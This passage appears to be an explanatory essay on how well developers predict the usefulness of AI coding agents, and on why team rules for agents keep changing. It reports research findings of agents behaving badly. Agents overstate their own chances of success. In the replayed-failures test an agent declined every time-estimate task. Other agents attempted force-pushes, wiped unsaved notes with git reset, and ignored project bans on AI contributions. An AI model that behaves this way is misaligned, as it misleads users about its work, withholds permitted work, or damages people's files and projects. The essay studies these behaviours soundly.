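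An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the average saving is

$$\frac{6 \times 5\% + 4 \times 60\%}{10} = 27\%.$$

If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is likely, but the argument assumes that AI would have helped more with the tasks developers withheld than with the ones they submitted. Developers chose which tasks to withhold by predicting where AI would help, and the first trial gives good reason to doubt such predictions.

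### Predictions task by task

The second trial's data offer a partial test of whether developers can tell which tasks AI will help with, because developers again forecast how long each task would take with and without it. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) ran this test in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced completion time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by about 5% on the others.

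Developers may be able to identify the tasks where AI helps more, yet greatly overestimate how much it helps. Saving an hour would cut a two-hour task by half and a four-hour task by a quarter. But the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and it reports no uncertainty intervals. AI can save an hour only on tasks that take more than an hour by hand, so the comparison may partly show that AI helps more with long tasks.

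*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compares a handful of engineers' expectations with their results on six robotics tasks over two days. Using the agent matched or beat working without AI on both days for only one of the tasks. The most experienced robotics engineer finished nothing with the agent on the second day, and the engineer who had used AI least was the most disappointed. The study is too small to support many conclusions about agents, but it suggests that knowing a field well isn't enough to predict what an agent will do in it.

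Developers' beliefs about their overall gains have grown much faster than the measured gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which means taking 67% less time. The 18% saving in the second trial makes a developer only about 1.2 times as fast. Not all of this gap is developers' error, because the survey covered different people and slightly newer tools, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

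Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become. Someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but they would never have spent two days on it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It reviewed the public work of the two whose work it could see and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

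*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of the research, finds the same pattern more widely. Studies of developers' perceptions report mostly positive results, while studies with objective measurements report many more neutral and negative ones.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues popularised the term "jagged frontier" in a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Consultants with AI did better than those without it on a range of tasks, but worse on another task that looked similar. The frontier is the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, and it is jagged because it doesn't follow what people find easy or hard.

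The consultants probably did worse because they trusted the AI on a task where they should have relied on themselves. Its being useless for the task wouldn't have been enough to hurt their work, since they could have ignored it. Coding agents' abilities are uneven too. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did well on the optimisation tasks in Multi-step SWE but badly on the version upgrades.

When a human colleague does one task well, that is good evidence that they can do related tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this inference fails for AI because models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as common sense and the flexibility to change approach after repeated failures. Suppose an agent builds a complete refunds page for the booking software in ten minutes. A developer might then expect it to easily make the monthly export match the invoices, which looks like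 a much smaller job, but that job depends on a time-zone difference that nobody has mentioned to the agent.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 areas, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

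For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of its chances on the other. When their estimates did change, they followed patterns that a statistical model could predict. A wrong answer changed people's minds more often than a right one, and failing an easy question greatly lowered their estimate of a model's chances on a hard one. These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they often misled people about AI. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed an almost identical question.

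A model's usefulness therefore depends partly on which questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues write its performance in use as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)),$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the questions people give model *f* that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model. Here, a model's behaviour also affects which questions it gets.

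In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The first model's user soon sees its limits, asks only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The second model's user sees it do advanced calculus and trusts it with all mathematics. If the three subjects come up equally often, a third of the second model's answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

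Whether that matters depends on the cost of mistakes, since the second user also gets more right answers. Suppose that using a right answer is worth 1 and avoiding a wrong one is worth α. If the answer is right with probability *p*, using it is worthwhile when

$$p \ge \alpha(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

If α is 1, a 50% chance of being right is enough. If α is 99, the user should be 99% sure.

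Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the actual answers of eight models. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57 out of 1. At 99% it had the worst, because its successes made people too confident about questions it got wrong. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations came from a statistical model of people who had seen only one answer. A developer who has used an agent for months knows much more about it, so the study is better evidence of how first impressions mislead than of how badly experienced users judge current agents.

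Developers can make better predictions by looking at an agent's record on similar work. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends estimating a task's complexity and checking the agent's results on benchmark tasks of similar difficulty, instead of relying on its overall score. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) show in *Agent psychometrics* that a statistical model can estimate an agent's chance of success on a task it hasn't tried. But some versions of the model use the task's tests and finished solution, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to delegate.

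Asking an agent whether it will succeed at a task is not a reliable way to find out. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

### When experience goes out of date

An accurate view of one model can soon be wrong about its successors, and even people who measure AI professionally misjudge how soon. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured 50% time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. On 14 January, Cotra, the METR researcher, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours.

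In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, already half the January forecast for December. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and raised it to more than 100 hours. Even at METR's estimated pace of one doubling every 4.3 months, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 60 hours by December. Both forecasts are hard to check because METR's original suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

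The experts in METR's first trial made the opposite mistake and expected far too much, so a rule drawn from that trial, such as "expect less than the experts say", would have failed here. People can overestimate how much today's model helps with ordinary work and also underestimate how quickly models will improve.

A model that is a few months newer can substantially speed up demanding work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task and an AI model, the pilot avoided the withheld tasks and refusals of the second trial. But it covered only one task and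 doesn't show how fast people would be without AI.

On everyday work, developers may not notice such a difference. Before the US government cut off access to Fable 5 in June, its users named it in 82% of their pull requests. In the two weeks after access returned, they named it in only 27%, according to Hua. The data don't show whether price, habit or satisfaction with the older model caused the drop. But a developer who gives a new model only the old model's tasks won't discover what else it can do.

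### The time spent checking

A developer can be right about how often an agent succeeds and still lose time by using it. Suppose a task takes time *T* by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes time *c*, and the result is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the developer does the task by hand. The average time is then

$$c + (1-p)T,$$

which is less than *T* only if *c* < *pT*. For a one-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the agent saves time only if instructions and checking take less than 30 minutes. At 20 minutes the average is 50 minutes, and at 40 minutes it is 70. A developer who mainly remembers that the agent wrote the code in three minutes could easily miss the difference.

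The screen recordings from METR's first trial show where some of the extra time went. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% of them said they read every line of its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work and 4% waiting for it. On a task that grew from 60 minutes to 71, that would be about six minutes of checking and three of waiting, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

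People also misjudge the time AI saves on much simpler work. In three experiments with 2,691 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that participants often used AI for tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking even when it was inefficient. Participants overestimated the time and effort it saved, which the researchers call the *efficiency-gain illusion*, and using it once made them more likely to use it again.

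In a company, a colleague often does part of the checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise as much. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's trials counted the developer's time but not the reviewer's, so a developer could correctly report saving an hour even if a colleague spent an extra hour reviewing the code.

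## Why do teams struggle to settle rules for using agents?

Teams struggle to settle rules for coding agents because models change before evidence about them appears, and because people seldom record why they added a rule. A rule against one model's mistake can become pointless when the next model stops making it. Rules about who checks a code change and who is responsible for it depend less on the model, although projects revise those too.

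### Evidence about replaced models

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept agents' patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, as METR estimates, they grow about 2.6-fold in six months. A longer horizon doesn't show that maintainers would accept more of a model's work, so METR's finding may have held for the newer models, but a team that based a rule on it in March had no way to know whether it did.

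Research on instruction files has the same problem. These files hold a project's standing instructions for coding agents and are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether they help. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are instructions that an agent opens only for a particular kind of job.

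| Study | Published | Newest models tested | Stronger models already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| METR's maintainer reviews | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Khatri | July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

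Automatic benchmarks can cover new models sooner. Cognition's October scores already included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while METR's maintainers had to read 296 patches. Evidence that depends on people's judgement takes longest to collect, and teams often need it most.

### What an instruction file changes

Instruction files have little measurable effect on whether agents solve a task. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, with and without the files that the projects' developers had written. The files raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. They also raised the average cost per task, from $1.15 to $1.30 for Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2. Files that the agents wrote themselves lowered the share of tasks solved by 2 points, which could also be chance.

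Khatri found much the same on 17 tasks from three projects. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Most near misses came from a lack of skill, which no file could supply. In one, the agent built the full optimisation the task required but introduced a bug. The study is small, though, and in Khatri's simulations an experiment of this size detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

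Agents read these files and act on them. One project's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. This comparison covers only a few tasks, but an experiment in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gives much clearer evidence.

In that experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol each extended a web service whose six existing functions all followed one convention, but the researchers wanted the new code to follow the opposite one. Without guidance, none of the 60 attempts used the preferred convention. With a written rule, 59 did, and with an example of the preferred code, 38 did. In a separate set of attempts, the rule worked every time, whether it was in the task description or in an instruction file.

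These results are compatible because a file can settle a choice between two working solutions without making an agent better at programming. In the booking software, the rule "use the existing month-end function" settles such a choice. Hidden tests pass whether or not the agent duplicates that function, so a study that counts only passing tests would record no benefit from the rule, even though the maintainer would much prefer the result.

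### Why the files keep growing

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), 78% of the developers surveyed said they changed their rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. But in the 1,540 changes the study recorded in open-source projects, people most often added background or more detail, which also makes the rules longer.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. People rarely removed instructions one by one. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed when somebody cleared out at least three-quarters of the file at once. The files then grew again, faster than before.

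People also deleted old instructions less often than new ones. Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can easily add an instruction, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. Suppose the booking project's file contains the line "Never work out next month by adding one". A new developer can't tell whether it still prevents a bug or applied only to code that has since been deleted. Running the agent without the line may not answer this, because another line might prevent the same mistake. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take 2³⁹ trials, or about 550 billion.

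Chakrabarti models the chance that somebody deletes an instruction as

$$h(a) \approx e^{-ba}\, s(a),$$

where *a* is the instruction's age in commits (saved changes to the file), $e^{-ba}$ is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for it, and $s(a)$ is the chance that the project no longer needs it. The data give *b* = 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every three commits and falls to around 1% after 20. According to the model, people never delete about three-quarters of instructions. A file that gains four with each commit would keep three of them for good.

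The deletion pattern alone doesn't prove that forgetting is the cause. The most useful instructions might survive longest, although a statistical model of that explanation fitted the data worse. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Chakrabarti had a language model maintain a set of instructions for 51 rounds. The model could learn the hidden requirements only from failures. Without comments, the set ended up 211% larger than necessary. When the model could write down the reason for each instruction, the set was only 1.4% larger than necessary and worked equally well. In the real projects, only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason.

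### Five old failures, replayed

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested whether some of these rules are still needed. Three agent tools made daily edits for six weeks to the author's own text files and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. After any mistake that could happen again, the author added a written rule or an automatic check and logged the reason. The written rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. The author then cut them by about a third, and over the next three weeks they grew by 27%.

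Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five of the 118 recorded failures and recreated the project as it stood just before each fix. For each one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times without the fix and three times with only that fix added.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old totals in the documents after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
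| Quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a `git reset` command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimated at least twice the true running time | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

Only the wrong totals came back. The automatic check then refused the agent's commit and listed the faulty lines, and the agent corrected them.

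The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The cover-letter test removed the automatic check but left a written ban on long dashes in place. In the `git reset` test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the block was never triggered. The rule on time estimates went untested because the agent declined all the time-estimate tasks. A different rule required it to postpone inessential work before a deadline, and the project's old deadlines looked close.

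The reversed decision was therefore the only case that tested a written rule by removing it, and three runs are very few. If a failure still happened in 30% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in any of the three would be about a third (0.7³ = 34%).

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated two of the tests on older models. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used a long dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 used none in six. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the running time in two of three attempts without the rule and two of three with it, so that rule may never have worked. The original failures happened with other models, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to an upgrade.

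Blocks on dangerous commands were still useful in everyday work. Over about three weeks, they stopped all four of the agents' attempts to force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. These results don't support removing a block just because a few test runs never triggered it.

Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures, although a single day of audits found 35 of them. A better model may not prevent this problem, because the documents go out of date whenever the project changes. Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known errors when it audited the documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends an automatic check for every fact that a program can verify, such as a total that must match the number of files.

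### Rules that newer models still need

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much older and newer models benefit from rules. If rules became unnecessary simply because models improved, newer models should benefit less. The study used rules that maintainers had added to real skills. The researchers wrote requests to which each rule applied, then gave models the version of the skill from before or after the rule was added. Across 16 open models, the version with the rule raised the share of answers that followed it by 41 percentage points. In 12 comparisons between older and newer models from the same family, any difference in this gain was probably under 8 points.

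Most of that gain came from rules that supplied information the old skill lacked. In one project, a new rule required the agent to run `allium check`, and the share of answers that included the command rose from 7% to 99%. Rules that named a new command or file path raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, compared with 8 points when the old skill already mentioned it. Even a very capable model may not use a command the project requires if the skill doesn't mention it.

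Agents carrying out tasks benefited less. With the new skill, Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 81% of tasks, up from 62%. Judges rated 65% of its results correct, up from 60%, but that difference could be due to chance. Only about a quarter of later changes to the relevant parts of a project needed the added rule, so its average benefit in daily work would be even smaller.

In one of every five combinations of rule and model, the rule made the prompt longer without a detectable gain. For 55 rules, this happened with at least half of the models. The models already did what 27 of these rules required, and mostly didn't follow the other 28 even when the prompt included them. A team could consider deleting a rule that agents already follow. If agents ignore a rule that matters, the team should rewrite it or replace it with an automatic check.

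This is consistent with the replayed failures, because the two studies covered different kinds of rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's reversed decision concerned a careless habit, which training can remove. Wang and colleagues selected rules that name a command, path or identifier, and their method left out many prohibitions. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the open models they tested were small, so a current leading agent might need fewer of these rules.

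### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects' rules are easier to compare than companies' rules because the projects publish them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83% allow or encourage AI-assisted code and 15% forbid it. About half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43% hold the human contributor responsible for the change.

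Four projects show how far these policies differ:

- Zig, a programming language, bans all AI-generated code and text.
- The Linux kernel allows AI tools and asks contributors to credit them.
- Mastodon, a social network, holds the human contributor solely responsible.
- Meilisearch, a search engine, required disclosure when Hora and colleagues surveyed it. By 11 November 2026 it refused any AI-generated content from outside contributors, according to the catalogue Open Source Says No.

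Other projects have become more permissive. NetBox, which documents computer networks, removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents instead.

The Godot game engine project tightened its contribution rules in June. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that AI has made pull requests easier to write but no easier to review, while the number of qualified reviewers has stayed the same. Volunteers also review partly to train newcomers who might become maintainers, and they find it demoralising when their advice goes to a machine instead. A better model would not solve either problem, and it could add to the reviewers' work by producing more plausible code.

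The policy still allows small changes, since Godot presumes that fewer than 15 lines of code are trivial. Another game engine, GameMaker, adopted the same guidelines on 1 December. According to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026), it will refuse pull requests made by agents, AI-written discussion and substantial AI code. People who make games with GameMaker can still use AI, since the rules apply only to contributors to the engine.

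Some objections have little to do with code quality. Members of Codeberg, an association that hosts free software, voted 358 to 144 in July to bar "vibe-coded" projects, which people make mostly by prompting an AI. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) argues that language models burden even people who don't use them and endanger free software as a whole, an objection that would remain even if models scored higher on benchmarks.

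Even projects that agree on disclosure can have incompatible rules. RustPython requires a line that names the AI tool and model, and forbids the co-author line that many agents add by default. Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to remove AI co-author lines and take responsibility for every line of code. The Linux kernel has stopped asking for model names, to avoid giving free advertising to companies that sell proprietary software. A contributor to several projects therefore can't use the same settings for all of them.

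These policies are also new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy, of which 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised half of them. Only 31 of the revisions had a clear explanation, and their most common purposes were to tighten quality controls, clarify disclosure and make people more accountable. In that small sample, maintainers mostly revised policies to control contributors' behaviour rather than to remove restrictions that a newer model had made unnecessary.

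### Agents rarely read the policy

Publishing a rule has little effect if agents never open the file that contains it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), Yang, He and Zhou gave four agents issues from 49 projects with rules for AI contributions. When the rule was outside the files that load automatically, the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs.

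Reminding the agents worked for some rules and failed for others. Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 37% of runs without a reminder and in 77% when its instruction file quoted the rule. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 4% of runs, but it always ran them after a message that named the broken rule. Without a reminder, no agent declined to contribute to a project that banned AI. Quoting the ban led GPT-5.5 to decline in 3 of 30 runs and changed nothing for three other agents. After a message named the violation, no agent withdrew its work more than 23% of the time.

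By contrast, agents followed the formatting rule in 59 of 60 attempts. Agents seem much more likely to follow a rule about how to do the work than a rule against doing it, especially when their user has just asked for it. They were working in a private copy, though, and a person could still have decided not to submit the result. Projects should therefore direct a ban at the people who submit code and not expect agents to enforce it.

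### Colleagues with different agents

Companies publish fewer of their rules, but review is a problem for them too. Chen and Stratton found that review took longer after programmers adopted agents, so a company's rules need to allow for the reviewer's time as well as the author's.

Colleagues may also use different agents. James Russo works at the video software company HeyGen, where employees can choose among several harnesses for a personal assistant. By August 2026, Russo did most coding in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and used Claude Fable 5 only to explore ideas, because Fable cost too much for daily work. A colleague with a different budget or different habits could reasonably do the opposite, and the two would learn different things about what agents can do.

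Khatri's results show why a shared list of suitable tasks might fail in such a team. Of the 15 tasks that both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 attempted, six had mixed results for only one of the two models. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all nine attempts and GPT-5.5 in six. On another, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in four and GPT-5.5 in none. A rule that agents may do a certain kind of task should therefore specify which agent, though a rule that somebody must test the result can apply to everyone.

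### Two views from practice

Russo has changed working methods every few months. In September 2025, Russo was still guiding models closely and compared them to junior engineers. Later that year, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 could work more independently. Russo approved every action by hand until about March 2026, then switched to a mode that approves most of them automatically. By August, agents were writing all of Russo's code.

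Russo still agrees on a plan with the agent, divides the work into pull requests small enough to review, reads each change and checks the outcome. Agents get read-only access where appropriate and need approval for destructive actions. Russo describes the human work at the beginning and end as heavier than the agent's work in between. This is the account of one experienced engineer who is enthusiastic about agents, and it includes no measurements of quality.

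Jason Gorman, who trains software teams, expects progress towards full independence to be slow. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. Each of these steps cuts the number of failures by a factor of ten. Gorman also argues that errors build up over a long job. If the model gets a step right with probability *C*, and a check catches a mistake with probability *P*, the step ends well with probability

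$$R = C + (1-C)P.$$

With *C* = 99% and *P* = 90%, *R* is 99.9%. The chance of completing 1,000 such steps without an uncaught error is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This calculation treats every uncaught error as fatal and independent of the others, which is too pessimistic for many jobs. A wrong search, for example, may waste only a few seconds.

Gorman bases the claim about equal difficulty on experience with high-reliability software, not on measurements of agents. In the BOBA-Bench chains, the rate of first failures fell by slightly more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, two releases later. If failures kept falling at that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about six releases. That would be fast compared with ordinary software, but the estimate extrapolates from only three models on small projects.

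Russo and Gorman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Russo has stopped writing code but still reviews it, and Gorman expects the most economical arrangement to keep a person involved. Gorman mainly warns against removing review, and Russo's experience doesn't contradict that warning. It is still uncertain how much review will be worth doing as failures become rarer.

### Which rules are likely to last?

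One way to sort rules is to ask what would make each one unnecessary.

| Rule | What would make it unnecessary | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Check the newest log entry first | A model that already does so | No failures in three runs without the rule |
| Run `allium check` | The project stops using the command | Older and newer models benefit about equally from rules of this kind |
| Keep pull requests small enough to review | Reviewers can handle more, or no longer read the code | Russo still does this after several changes of tool |
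| A named person answers for the change | The project holds somebody else responsible | Some projects have strengthened such rules |

The evidence partly supports the idea that rules about a model's weaknesses become outdated while rules about checking, scope and responsibility last. But some rules about checking and scope also depend on the model. Approving every command by hand is a form of checking, and Russo gave it up within months. "Give agents only tasks that take under an hour" limits scope, but a model with a longer time horizon could make it too strict. By contrast, the coding tool Kilo Code limits each contributor to three open pull requests, which protects reviewers' time and would make sense however good the model was.

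Automatic checks can also go out of date or have gaps. The block on `git reset` in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project missed the command when it included an extra option, and it stopped a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. Responsibility rules depend least on technical details, but they don't find mistakes, so a team also needs verification from outside the agent. Most of these policies are less than a year old, too new to show that any of them will last.

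Teams can make a rule easier to retire by recording why they added it, which model made the mistake and which task exposed it. In the booking project, the team might record that an agent once tried to use a thirteenth month while fixing the December export. After a model upgrade, a developer could repeat that task without the rule. The team should keep the task even if it deletes the rule, because a later model might still fail it.

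Three runs without a failure are too few for this decision. A team needs 29 such runs to be 95% confident that a failure happens less than 10% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 short sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so for small tasks a team can afford to repeat the test at every upgrade. If the mistake could wipe a customer's bookings, a failure rate just under 10% would still be far too high, and the team should keep the safeguard.
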